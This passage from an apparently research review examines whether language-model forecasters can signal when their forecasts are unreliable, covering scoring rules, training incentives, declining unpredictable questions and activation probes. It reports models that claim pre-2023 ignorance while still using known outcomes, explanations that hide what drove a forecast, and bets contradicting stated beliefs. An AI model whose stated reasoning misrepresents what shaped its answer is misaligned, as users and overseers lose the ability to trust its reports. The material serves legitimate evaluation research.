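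Liptay and colleagues also ran the Claude agent eight times on each of 200 questions, chosen partly because another model had scored poorly on them. All eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50% for 89 questions and on the right side for 36. A user who treated agreement between runs as a sign of reliability would have trusted many more wrong forecasts than right ones. The sample exaggerates this danger because selecting for poor scores favours questions with surprising outcomes. Some of the forecasts on the 89 questions may have been reasonable, even though the less likely outcome occurred.

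### Doubt in the words and not in the number

In another of the experts' cases, the agent had to forecast whether a Nigerian university union, which had begun a two-week warning strike, would declare a new national strike of at least a week by the end of 2025. The agent wrote in its research notes that the union would meet again before deciding what to do next. It left this out of its final rationale, relied instead on the union president's warning that there would be "no going back", and put the probability of a new strike at 72%. The union suspended its strike and later signed an agreement with the government. A user who read only the rationale would not have seen that the union had yet to decide, which was a good reason to doubt the forecast.

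Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found a starker mismatch in a model they had trained. It twice gave a forecast of complete certainty although its wording left some room for error. In one case it wrote, "Therefore, unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." In the other, asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it called the probability "almost zero" and then entered exactly zero.

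The training method explains much of this. Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. They started from a model with 14 billion parameters, gave it questions from Polymarket with related headlines, and rewarded each forecast with the negative of its Brier score. The standard method they tried first generates several forecasts per question and converts each reward r into

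A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. The division by σ removes the size of the error. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model generates one forecast of 90% and one of 100%. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.01 and 0. If it doesn't, they are −0.81 and −1. On average, 90% earns 0.01 more. After the division, though, the better forecast of the pair always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so the forecast of 100% comes out ahead nine times in ten, and the training pushes the model towards certainty.

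The model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, the share fell to 7.9%. It was 13.1% for a version trained on more questions, with penalties for faulty output. These shares alone don't measure error, because many events deserve a forecast of 2% or 98%. The best trained system forecast fairly well, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.190 on 1,265 test questions, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

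One striking sentence, from a version with a known defect, can't show how often a model's words disagree with its probabilities. But such a mismatch would barely affect the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy. If there was a 5% chance that the model was missing something that would make its forecast wrong, it should have said 95%. Saying 100% instead worsened its expected Brier score by only 0.0025. A logarithmic score would have been infinitely bad if the event didn't happen.

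Training also discourages the model from declining to answer. Turtel and colleagues gave a reply without a usable probability the same reward as a completely wrong forecast, so a bare 50% always earned more than "this cannot be known". *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with several different scoring rules as rewards. Every version had a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error than the original model on 965 new questions. At most 0.27% of each version's 4,825 forecasts, or about 13, were missing or unreadable. Training on outcomes can evidently improve a model's probabilities, but too few forecasts were missing to test whether models decline the right questions.

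### Models told to forget what they know

Researchers can score a model's forecasts on old questions immediately, but the model may have read about the outcomes in training. One common remedy is to tell it to use only what was known before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow this instruction. They gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and others resolved after every cutoff.

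If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets. Without it, they did much better on the older questions, and adding it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data covers elections and wars heavily.

In most cases, the only sign that a model had learned the outcome was that its forecasts were too accurate. An automated check, which agreed with human readers on 94% of a small sample, found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations. Yet these models still had a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did, 0.097 in Brier score against 0.067. Some failures were easy to see, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a country would join NATO in 2023 and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments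 had already ratified.

Two comparisons make it unlikely that the newer questions were simply harder. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran later, scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, they scored about the same. Early forecasts by humans on Metaculus also scored similarly on both sets, with 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models' figures in that comparison don't quite match those elsewhere in the paper, but under the instruction, even the models without reasoning training had an average gap of at least 0.064, about six times the human gap. Business questions were an exception, with a gap of only 0.010.

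Li, Wang and colleagues instructed the models to act ignorant, and the models disclaimed knowledge that still shaped their forecasts. A user who treats such disclaimers as a warning might read "based only on information to January 2023, I put this at 4%" and discard a forecast that drew on the actual outcome. The results show that a model's explanation is a poor way to check what went into its forecast. They don't show that admissions of ignorance are unreliable when a model makes them unprompted.

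Testing a model's admissions of ignorance on old questions can mislead, because the model may have information about the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such information can leak into these tests in many ways. Liptay and colleagues found an example in BTF-2, where Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to draw on knowledge from after the questions were written.

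### Prediction markets before and after the cutoff

Li, Li and Cong looked for a similar break in a larger set of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. They gave six models only the question. On questions resolved after the end of June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. Of the two older Alibaba models, Qwen2.5 32B scored about the same as the base rate and Qwen2.5 7B scored worse.

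The paper calls the later questions "post-cutoff", but it lists cutoffs after June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, so those models may have known some of the outcomes. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025 and had the best score of all. The modest advantage over the base rate therefore looks real, at least for that model.

None of the Claude models did better on the older questions, whose outcomes they could have learned. This seems to conflict with the sharp break that Li, Wang and colleagues found, though the two studies used different questions and models. The Claude models may have shown no advantage because training data contains little about obscure markets. The results for prominent markets, measured by trading volume, fit this explanation. Before the cutoff, every Claude model did at least as well on heavily traded questions as on lightly traded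 ones, but after it, every one did worse on the heavily traded questions. A model may therefore be less reliable on new questions about a subject even if it has read a lot about it, so familiarity would be a bad basis for deciding when to admit ignorance.

The models' errors also became more alike after the cutoff. The average correlation between two models' squared errors on the same events rose from 0.42 to 0.62, mostly among the Claude models. Shared blind spots could cause this, but so could sensible forecasts that agree. If every model gives an event a 20% chance, they all score well if it doesn't happen and badly if it does. The correlation still suggests that asking a second Claude model would seldom expose an error in the first.

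### Errors on extreme outcomes

Yes/no questions can hide errors about how extreme an outcome might be. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for whole distributions, such as a range of possible case numbers in an epidemic. They focused on quantities that grow ever faster and may then abruptly change course. More capable models made worse forecasts of these quantities, both in simulated epidemics and in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

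The errors were concentrated in the highest estimates. More capable models raised these further, consistent with aggressive extrapolation of growth, but barely changed their lowest estimates. Epidemics slow down as they run short of people to infect, but knowledge of the subject did not reliably correct the forecasts. In the Llama 3.1 family, both larger model size and post-training made the problem worse.

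If two models both give a 90% chance that an outbreak will pass 10,000 cases, they will get the same Brier score. But if one puts the worst plausible case at 50,000 and the other at two million, a hospital planning for the worst case would act very differently on the two forecasts. Merrill and colleagues found that scoring the same outputs at a single conventional threshold reversed the result and made the more capable models look better.

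This failure differs from the overconfidence in KalshiBench. Raising the top of a range without moving the bottom makes the range wider, which would normally be a sign of caution. These models in effect stated more uncertainty and made worse forecasts. An admission of ignorance beside such a range might be justified, but the user could not tell from it that the upper end was the part to distrust.

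Rare events raise a related problem even for yes/no forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. Forecasting the base rate for every question gives an average Brier score of 0.149. Perfect forecasts on the rare-event questions would lower it only to 0.125, while perfect forecasts on the others would lower it to 0.024. A flag that picked out badly misjudged rare events could be very valuable to an insurer but hardly change the average score.

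### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared the Brier scores of forecasts with and without an admission of ignorance. The nearest is *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), which had models rate their confidence after each forecast and plotted the Brier score against that rating. If the ratings were informative, scores should have worsened as confidence fell. The relationship was noisy, and lower confidence did not generally correspond to a particular level of error.

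Two other measures did better. The spread of repeated forecasts tracked errors fairly well, but it was much less informative among the most uncertain cases. The second measure came from a calibrator that expresses each forecast as a Beta distribution, a curve over all the probabilities the event might have. Forecasts with wider curves scored worse, and the human forecasts used for comparison showed a similar pattern.

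That success may owe a good deal to the stated probability. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean m and parameters α and β is

m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1),

and the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast of m is m(1 − m). Both are largest at 50%. Even if α + β were the same for every question, so that the calibrator claimed to know equally much about each, its variance would still rise and fall with the Brier score. To show that the width of the curve adds something, the comparison would have to be between forecasts with the same mean.

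The self-ratings face the same requirement, and they are also graded scores that the researchers asked for. A written admission such as "nobody can know this" might carry information that a rating leaves out, so the ratings' poor performance is only an indirect reason to doubt written admissions.

A researcher could run the direct test without waiting for new outcomes. FutureSearch has released the BTF-2 questions with background research and outcomes, and any model whose training data ends before October 2025 could forecast them and say what it does not know. Models with later training data would need newer questions. If a model admitted ignorance on about a fifth of the 1,417 questions, and the questions are mostly independent, the sample would be large enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points in event rates but far too small to detect a gap of five.

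## Experiments with future events that cannot be predicted

One experiment, reported in an August 2026 preprint by a single researcher, comes close to testing whether models decline the right questions about the future. The researcher asked 12 leading models questions such as whether a company's shares would close higher ten trading days later. The models could answer with a probability, call a search tool, or decline. The researcher counted declining as the only right choice, because price movements over so short a period are close to coin tosses and a search can't find a future price.

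### More data, more answers

The main set had 40 questions about stocks, balanced between rises and falls and all dated after the models' training data ended. The researcher asked each question with different amounts of evidence. The fullest version included a panel like those on trading websites, with recent prices and technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices and trading volumes).

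| Evidence shown with the question | Share answered |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel for the stock | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different stock | 3.5% |

The models were about eight times as likely to answer with the full panel as without it. They almost always declined when the panel plainly belonged to another stock, so the mere presence of numbers does not explain the increase. In a smaller test with seven models and 16 cryptocurrency questions, the answer rate rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

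The researcher then repeated the experiment on cryptocurrencies, sports and weather. With the full panel, the models answered 34.7% of the unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies, 36.8% about sports and 55.7% about weather. With no data, they answered fewer than 10% in each field. The researcher also added matched questions whose answers the same panels already showed, such as whether a price had risen since an earlier date. The models answered nearly all of these, with one error in 859 answers. They could evidently read the panels, so misreading doesn't explain why they answered the unpredictable questions.

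The weather result is the least convincing. The weather panel included the chance of rain from a real forecasting system, which the researcher acknowledges still has some skill ten days ahead. A model that saw a 70% chance of rain and answered 70% may have been right to do so. Sports results are also partly predictable from teams' past records. The cryptocurrency and stock questions are better examples of events that can't be predicted from the available information.

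### False numbers and different models

To test whether the information in a panel mattered, the researcher gave the 12 models from the second experiment 24 price questions with false figures in the panels. In one version, six indicators came from an earlier date for the same asset. In another, everything except the asset's name came from a different date, and the figures were adjusted to agree with one another. The models answered 37.6% of questions with the real panel, 38.3% with the six false indicators and 36.8% when everything but the name was false.

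The paper describes the 24.5% baseline as having no panel, but its appendix lists a price, a weekly change and two indicators for it. The individual results also suggest that the baseline included data. OpenAI's two models answered at least 88% of its questions, which they can't have done on the bare stock questions, because all 12 models together answered only 6.5% of those. The increase of about 13 points therefore probably measures the effect of using a fuller panel instead of a shorter one.

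The averages also combine very different behaviours. The last column of the table gives the answer rates for the full panels on cryptocurrencies, sports and weather.

| Model | Short display | Real panel | False indicators | Three other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 86.1% |
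| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4–17% | 4–17% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4–17% | 4–17% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |

The three Claude models account for about three-quarters of the increase from the short display to the real panel. Most of Qwen's replies were unreadable and counted as not answering, so its zeros do not show that it declined to answer.

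These differences weaken the claim that false data works as well as real data. Five models made the same choice on every question, so their results could not reveal a difference between the panels. Among the other seven, the 90% interval for the rate with false indicators ran from 3.6 points below the rate with real ones to 5.4 points above it. The upper end is slightly outside the five-point margin within which the researcher, who chose it after seeing the results, treats two rates as equal. The Claude models answered 11 points more often with false indicators than with real ones, but equally often with the real panel and the wholly false one. The results do support the weaker conclusion that models which respond to a panel at all respond strongly even when its numbers are wrong.

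The models' mistake was to treat any such panel as a reason to pick a direction, since even the real one had almost no predictive value. Believing the false panel was not a failure of reasoning, because the models could not have known that the numbers were wrong, and a person shown the same panel would have been fooled too.

A user can't assume that a model will decline different kinds of questions equally often. Haiku answered nearly half of the questions with real panels in one experiment and none in the other, while the share Opus answered rose from 12.5% to 86.1%. The researcher attributes these changes to the different sets of questions. A user who had seen Opus decline most of the price questions would have wrongly expected it to do the same with sports and weather.

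### Asking first whether the question can be known

The researcher also asked the models to decide first whether the answer to a question could be known, and then choose what to do. On the stock questions with full panels, the models called the outcome irreducible, meaning that no information could settle it, 90% of the time. Of all the questions they labeled irreducible, including those without data, they answered only 0.4%. The instruction cut the overall answer rate with full panels from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable loss on answerable questions.

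Lengthening a prompt might change a model's behaviour regardless of the added content, so the researcher also tested a placebo, an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent. The answer rate with the placebo was 47.6%. Some models answered more often, apparently because they took diligence to mean using the data on the panel. The question about knowability must therefore have caused most of the drop.

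The 0.4% figure is weaker evidence of the models' judgement than it may seem. The models labelled roughly 430 of the about 480 replies with full panels irreducible. They answered four of those and about 45 of the remaining 50 or so, so whether they answered depended almost entirely on the label. This shows that the models acted consistently with what they had just written, but not that they could tell more predictable stocks from less predictable ones.

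The label would also be a poor flag on these questions. If models flag 90% of forecasts, even a ten-point gap between the event rates of flagged and unflagged forecasts would lower the Brier score by only 0.0009, by the earlier formula. The gap cannot be measured here because a model that declines to answer gives no probability.

Even so, the instruction takes almost no effort to try. A trader whose assistant keeps recommending trades based on a price chart could add it and probably get fewer recommendations. But someone who wants a probability for a council vote could lose a usable forecast, because a model might well classify an undecided vote as irreducibly uncertain too.

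### How bad were the forecasts?

The models gave 257 forecasts on the stock questions with full panels. Their average Brier score was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always forecasting 50%. The difference was 0.031 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.056). The AUROC was 0.346, so the models tended to give higher probabilities to stocks that fell than to stocks that rose.

| Stated probability of a rise | Forecasts | Prices that rose |
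|---|---|---|
| 35–45% | 96 | 66.7% |
| 55–65% | 85 | 35.3% |

Both groups of forecasts were clearly unreliable. But the average forecast was 49.1%, close to the 50.6% of prices that rose, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the problem. ECE was also a poor guide, since it rose from 0.079 to 0.211 when the researcher sorted the forecasts into ten bins instead of five.

Models with no information about future prices should score an AUROC of about 0.5. The actual result was much lower, possibly because prices reversed during the test period. The models mostly followed recent price trends and agreed with each other 90% of the time, so a reversal would have made them all wrong together. The average forecast was 7.7 points away from 50% and pointed in the right direction 35.6% of the time. If the trends had continued and the same forecasts had been right 64.4% of the time, their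 Brier score would have been about 0.23 and they would have looked mildly skilful.

The reported interval for the AUROC, 0.280 to 0.413, is about what the standard formula gives for 257 independent forecasts, but those forecasts covered only 40 price movements. If the models agreed so closely that their forecasts held no more information than 40 independent ones, the interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.52, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Movements in the same weeks would also tend to go together, reducing the information further. The results are good evidence that the models had no useful knowledge of future prices, but only weak evidence that they would be wrong more often than right in another period.

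### Whether a probability near 50% is an error

Adding the panel raised the answer rate by 48 points but moved the average stated probability only from 4.7 to 7.7 points away from 50%. The researcher concludes that the models' actions changed a great deal while their beliefs hardly changed, and regards each answer as a failure to decline, though whether it is one depends on the answer's purpose.

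If a short-term price movement is like a coin toss, then 50% is the correct forecast, and giving it doesn't imply knowledge the model lacks. An answer of 52% is nearly right. The experiment counts both answers as errors, no different from an answer of 90%.

If every forecast were 7.7 points away from 50% and the outcomes were true coin tosses, the expected Brier score would be 0.25 + 0.077², or about 0.256, only slightly worse than the 0.250 for forecasts of exactly 50%. Most of the excess in the observed 0.281 came from forecasts that leaned the wrong way. A user who took the forecasts at face value would have seen that the models were far from certain.

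A problem remains if the user or the model acts as if the forecast were stronger than it is. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence that a model's stated probability is a poor guide to what it will do. They asked seven models for their confidence about open Metaculus questions, then showed them the current odds and asked them to bet according to their beliefs. The models bet on the side implied by their own confidence at most 79% of the time in any test, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases.

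The models saw the market odds only when they bet, and a sensible forecaster might then have moved its estimate towards those odds. That could explain bets that were too small, but it would not normally lead a model to bet on the wrong side. If a model gives an event 60% and the market gives it 80%, "no" is still the better bet at any estimate between the two. Most of the models also understood betting. When Pal and colleagues offered them mispriced odds on a fair coin, six of the seven always chose the better side.

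The August experiment showed a similar contrast: models handled a labelled fair coin almost perfectly but often answered when an equally unpredictable event appeared inside a market panel. A forecast of 54% can therefore be harmless even if the model that gave it would buy the shares. For someone who only reads the forecast, however, the stated probability was a more useful warning than whether the model answered or declined.

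### A lookup compared with a coin toss

In another test, six open models reported how much predictive edge they had on a mixture of answerable and unpredictable questions. The reported edge separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.887, the preprint's most encouraging figure for admissions of ignorance. A cut-off on the edge sorted 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices to answer or decline. The latter figure counts every tool call as a mistake, and excluding tool calls raises it to 73.9%. In 89% of cases where the models answered an unpredictable question, they had also reported almost no edge.

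So the models' replies contained information about which questions were unpredictable, but the models often failed to use it when choosing what to do. The comparison was easy, though, because the panel contained the answer to every answerable question, as when a model has to compare today's price with an earlier one. A forecaster needs to make a finer distinction. It is useful for a model to tell whether council minutes already record a tram line's approval or the vote is still undecided. But a model that can do this may still be unable to tell whether to trust its 80% forecast for the tram line more than its 80% forecast for the takeover of a small company.

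The stated probability might give the same information as the model's admissions of ignorance. A model that reads an answer off a panel can give a probability close to 0% or 100%, and one that faces a coin toss can give one close to 50%. Only comparing forecasts with the same stated probability could show that the admissions add anything.

The wording of the questions could also have helped the models. The unpredictable questions asked about the future and the answerable ones about the present, so declining every question that contained "will" would have separated them perfectly. Many earlier tests with unanswerable questions have the same weakness. The models with full panels didn't follow such a rule when deciding whether to answer, since they answered so many questions about the future, but their reported edge may still have reflected the tense. The researcher ran a control for this only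 on a small model trained to decline.

### Teaching a small model to decline

That model was Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters. The researcher trained it on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars, timers and calendars. Half of the unpredictable cases included a detailed but useless panel. Each of these was matched with a case in which the panel did settle the question, so that the model would not learn to decline whenever it saw a panel. The training examples also included written reasoning that led to the right choice.

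After training, the model answered none of the 40 stock questions at any level of evidence, although the training data contained no stocks. With only 40 questions, the true rate of answering could be as high as 8.8%. When shown two prices, the model called the search tool for 27 of the 40 questions instead of declining outright. A further stage of training, on pairs of good and bad replies, reduced that to one.

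The training also carried over to questions about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather. The researcher measured this with Youden's J, which here is the percentage of unpredictable questions the model declines minus the percentage of answerable questions it declines. A perfect score is 100, and a model that declines everything scores zero. Models from six separate training runs scored 62–100 on cryptocurrencies, 83–100 on sports and 75–100 on weather. The best model without this training, Grok 4.3, scored 88 across the three fields under a different prompt, and the two GPT models scored zero.

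The training data included 24 questions about sports matches, so the researcher removed them and trained the model four more times. The sports scores stayed between 83 and 100, but the lowest scores fell to 46 for cryptocurrencies and 54 for weather. The removed questions made up fewer than 5% of the cases, yet removing them made the results in other fields less stable, which suggests the training set was barely large enough.

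To test whether the trained model was only reacting to the future tense, it was given 240 new questions. Some were about the future but had a definite answer, such as whether an alarm set to go off in 25 minutes would ring before the hour. Others were about the present but depended on something hidden, such as a die already rolled and covered. The model declined none of the 48 answerable questions about the future and all 54 unknowable ones about the present, so it had learned more than to avoid the word "will". It may have relied partly on words such as "fair" and "covered", though it also declined in the market panels, which contained no such words.

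Most of the 54 hidden-state questions had an answer that somebody could have found by looking, and only 15 were unpredictable in the sense of this experiment. The model declined both kinds, so it treated a gap in its knowledge, such as the value of a covered die, the same way as an unpredictable event, such as next week's price. A forecasting system that did this would decline questions that a single search could answer.

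The training worked reliably only when the response format left room for reasoning. When the format allowed only a decision and a probability, the model wrote no reasoning, and the results varied widely between runs. One run scored 83 or more in every field, while another scored zero in all three. The model got between 46% and 78% of answerable questions right with this format, compared with at least 89% when it had room to reason. The two formats were tested on different questions, so the format may not explain the whole drop. But the answers were readable on the panels in both cases, and a change of subject alone should not have made them so much harder to find.

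In the runs with all 540 cases, the model usually called the search tool when it should have declined, but it still seldom answered the unpredictable questions. The runs without the sports cases went worse. In one of them, the model answered every cryptocurrency and weather question, and its forecasts were on average 18.5 points from 50%, more than twice the distance for the untrained leading models on stocks. A developer who had tested this model only in the roomier format would have expected it to decline.

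Training also damaged the probabilities. The training examples gave 90% for every "yes" and 10% for every "no". In the format without reasoning, the model stated an average confidence of 84.0% on answerable questions but got 57.2% right. Even in a format with room for a sentence of reasoning, it gave exactly 50% for nine of the 11 stock questions whose right answer was "yes", although the answer was on the panel. In one of these replies, it wrote that the price had risen, so the answer was yes, and then entered 50%. Training a model to give both probabilities and admissions of ignorance would require examples with a proper range of probabilities, including well-supported forecasts of uncertain events.

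### What happens with ordinary questions

Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to avoid questions like the ones in this experiment. The screening instructions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) give a coin toss as an example of a bad question, because a forecaster can do little more than state the base rate. They rate a question about the future price of Bitcoin as acceptable, since options prices imply a probability, and one about a contested election as better, because research should change the forecast. Models that learn to decline coin tosses have learned to recognise the questions on which a forecaster is least useful. Recognising when to admit ignorance is harder for contested elections, because a good forecaster knows something about them and a poor one may not notice how little it knows.

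Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave models the option to decline ordinary questions. They tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 ForecastBench questions on subjects such as elections, conflict and the economy. One prompt told the models to give no forecast if they believed they could not forecast the question. This prompt accounted for 38% of the study's 419 missing forecasts, so the models declined about 40% of the questions under it.

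When the models were allowed to decline, the 238 forecasts they still gave were no more accurate than their forecasts on the same questions under a plain prompt. The Brier scores differed by 0.002, which could easily be chance (p = 0.74). Because this comparison leaves out the questions the models declined, it can't show whether they would have forecast those questions badly.

The data needed to answer this should already exist. Under the plain prompt, the same models forecast nearly all of the questions they had declined under the other prompt, so about 150 forecasts can be matched with an admission of ignorance. Schoenegger and colleagues could compare how often the events happened for these forecasts and for the rest, at similar stated probabilities. The sample is small. Even if the outcomes were independent, the comparison would reliably detect only a gap of about 14 percentage points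 or more, and it is less sensitive than that because the four models forecast the same 100 events. Still, it would test admissions of ignorance on questions that people actually want forecast, with little extra work.

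## Signals inside the model and training to admit ignorance

A model might give an 80% chance to a tram plan that the council has withdrawn, and add no disclaimer. Its internal state may be the same as for a sound forecast, in which case only more information will help. Or the state may reflect the problem without affecting the reply, and a developer could then detect the problem from that state or train the model to mention it.

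### Reading a model's activations

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers while leaving the model unchanged. One of the simplest kinds takes the average activations for questions the model got right, μ₁, and for those it got wrong, μ₀. The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction, and the score of a new question with activations h is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

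score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on the activations of six open models at the end of each question, before the models had written anything. The training questions were trivia, and the test questions also covered other subjects. The paper compares the probes with the confidence the models stated when asked and with a predictor that used only the question's text. The table gives each method's AUROC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

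| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| School maths problems in words (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

On factual questions, the activations contained information missing from the stated confidence. On trivia, though, the text predictor beat the probe for the other five models, so much of what a probe detects there may be how hard the question looks. The probe did no better than guessing on the GSM8K problems, which require several steps of reasoning, and forecasts usually depend on reasoning too.

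Some of the models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. These replies had the lowest probe scores, lower than most wrong answers, which is fairly good evidence that unprompted admissions of ignorance reflect something inside the model. The probe's training may have exaggerated the pattern, because it counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer and so pulled the probe's direction towards such replies. Low scores also did not always indicate ignorance, since Mistral 7B gave the right birth year for the actor Jim Carter with one of its lowest scores.

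### Recognising an unsolvable problem and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models on unsolvable maths problems, such as one that uses an undefined operation. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so for only 17–54% of the unsolvable problems. In some failures, the model invented details, such as a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In others, it kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

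When the researchers interrupted models that were reasoning in circles and demanded an immediate answer, the models could correctly say "I don't know" in more than half of the cases. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable and often got a correct explanation, but that request tells the model that the problem is unanswerable. The probes are better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained them on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, and most could distinguish the two with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

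They then used the probes to monitor the reasoning and push the model towards abstaining when a problem looked unsolvable. Abstention on unsolvable problems rose to 61–78%, while accuracy on solvable ones changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The signal was therefore strong enough to act on, but a person who read the reasoning might have found the same warning. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, as would happen if they were partly picking up doubts that the model had already written down.

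Several papers from 2026 suggest that the signal reaches the reply but is too weak to change it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) computes a margin between answering and abstaining just before a model replies. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin was lower for unanswerable questions, but 27% of them still fell on the answering side, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had models judge whether something was valid. The gap between their internal scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid cases with an AUROC of 0.887, but the scores favoured "yes" so strongly that the models always said it. Moving the cut-off raised their accuracy to 81% without a probe. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested 12 ideas about how one part of a network might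 register an unanswerable question while another part did not, and found no consistent split.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues instead that models have information about their own accuracy but fail to express it in their stated confidence. It finds that the accuracy signal and the stated confidence lie along nearly perpendicular directions inside the model. But values along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together from question to question, so the angle alone doesn't prove that the stated confidence is independent of the signal.

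### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

A signal that detects unanswerable questions may not help detect wrong answers. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, sorted five models' replies to the SelfAware questions into right answers, wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. Probes separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97–0.99, but the same scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This remained true when Wagner left the wrong answers out of the training data. By contrast, the probability that the models gave to their own wording was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but about the same for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions.

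A probe could recognise questions "nobody can know" very accurately and still be useless for finding bad forecasts, because a model's forecasts may be sound on questions that look unanswerable and wrong on ordinary ones.

The near-perfect scores also depend heavily on the question set. A classifier that saw only which words each question contained reached 0.87. Wagner's second test used real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. On these, the word-only classifier scored 0.59, trained probes 0.69–0.73 and the simple difference of averages 0.74–0.78. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.43–0.67. This is moderate evidence that the models contain a signal missing from their answers, for questions that resemble the withdrawn tram plan example. Instructing a model to check premises made it challenge sound ones as well as false ones,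 with a false-challenge rate of 57%. When Wagner applied the instruction only where a probe suggested a problem, the challenges were right three times as often.

### Probes of forecasting models

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested probes on forecasts in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They work at Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, and at Eternis, which built the study's main model, EF-8B. The model has eight billion parameters and learned to forecast from questions with known outcomes. The questions come from the OpenForesight collection and ask for a short answer, such as the stadium that will host a football match. Most prompts include summaries of news articles. The model gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right, so its forecasts differ slightly from the yes/no forecasts in most tournaments.

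EF-8B was right about 37% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%. The researchers trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They then compared the best probe with the stated confidence on 302 new questions, with ten attempts at each, and repeated the test on two general models not trained for this task.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
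|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

For EF-8B, the probe halved the calibration error. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. But the probe was no better than the stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Recalibrating the stated confidence could correct much of the overconfidence without using the model's internals, so the probe should be compared with the recalibrated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues made that comparison for a model trained on mathematics, and the recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

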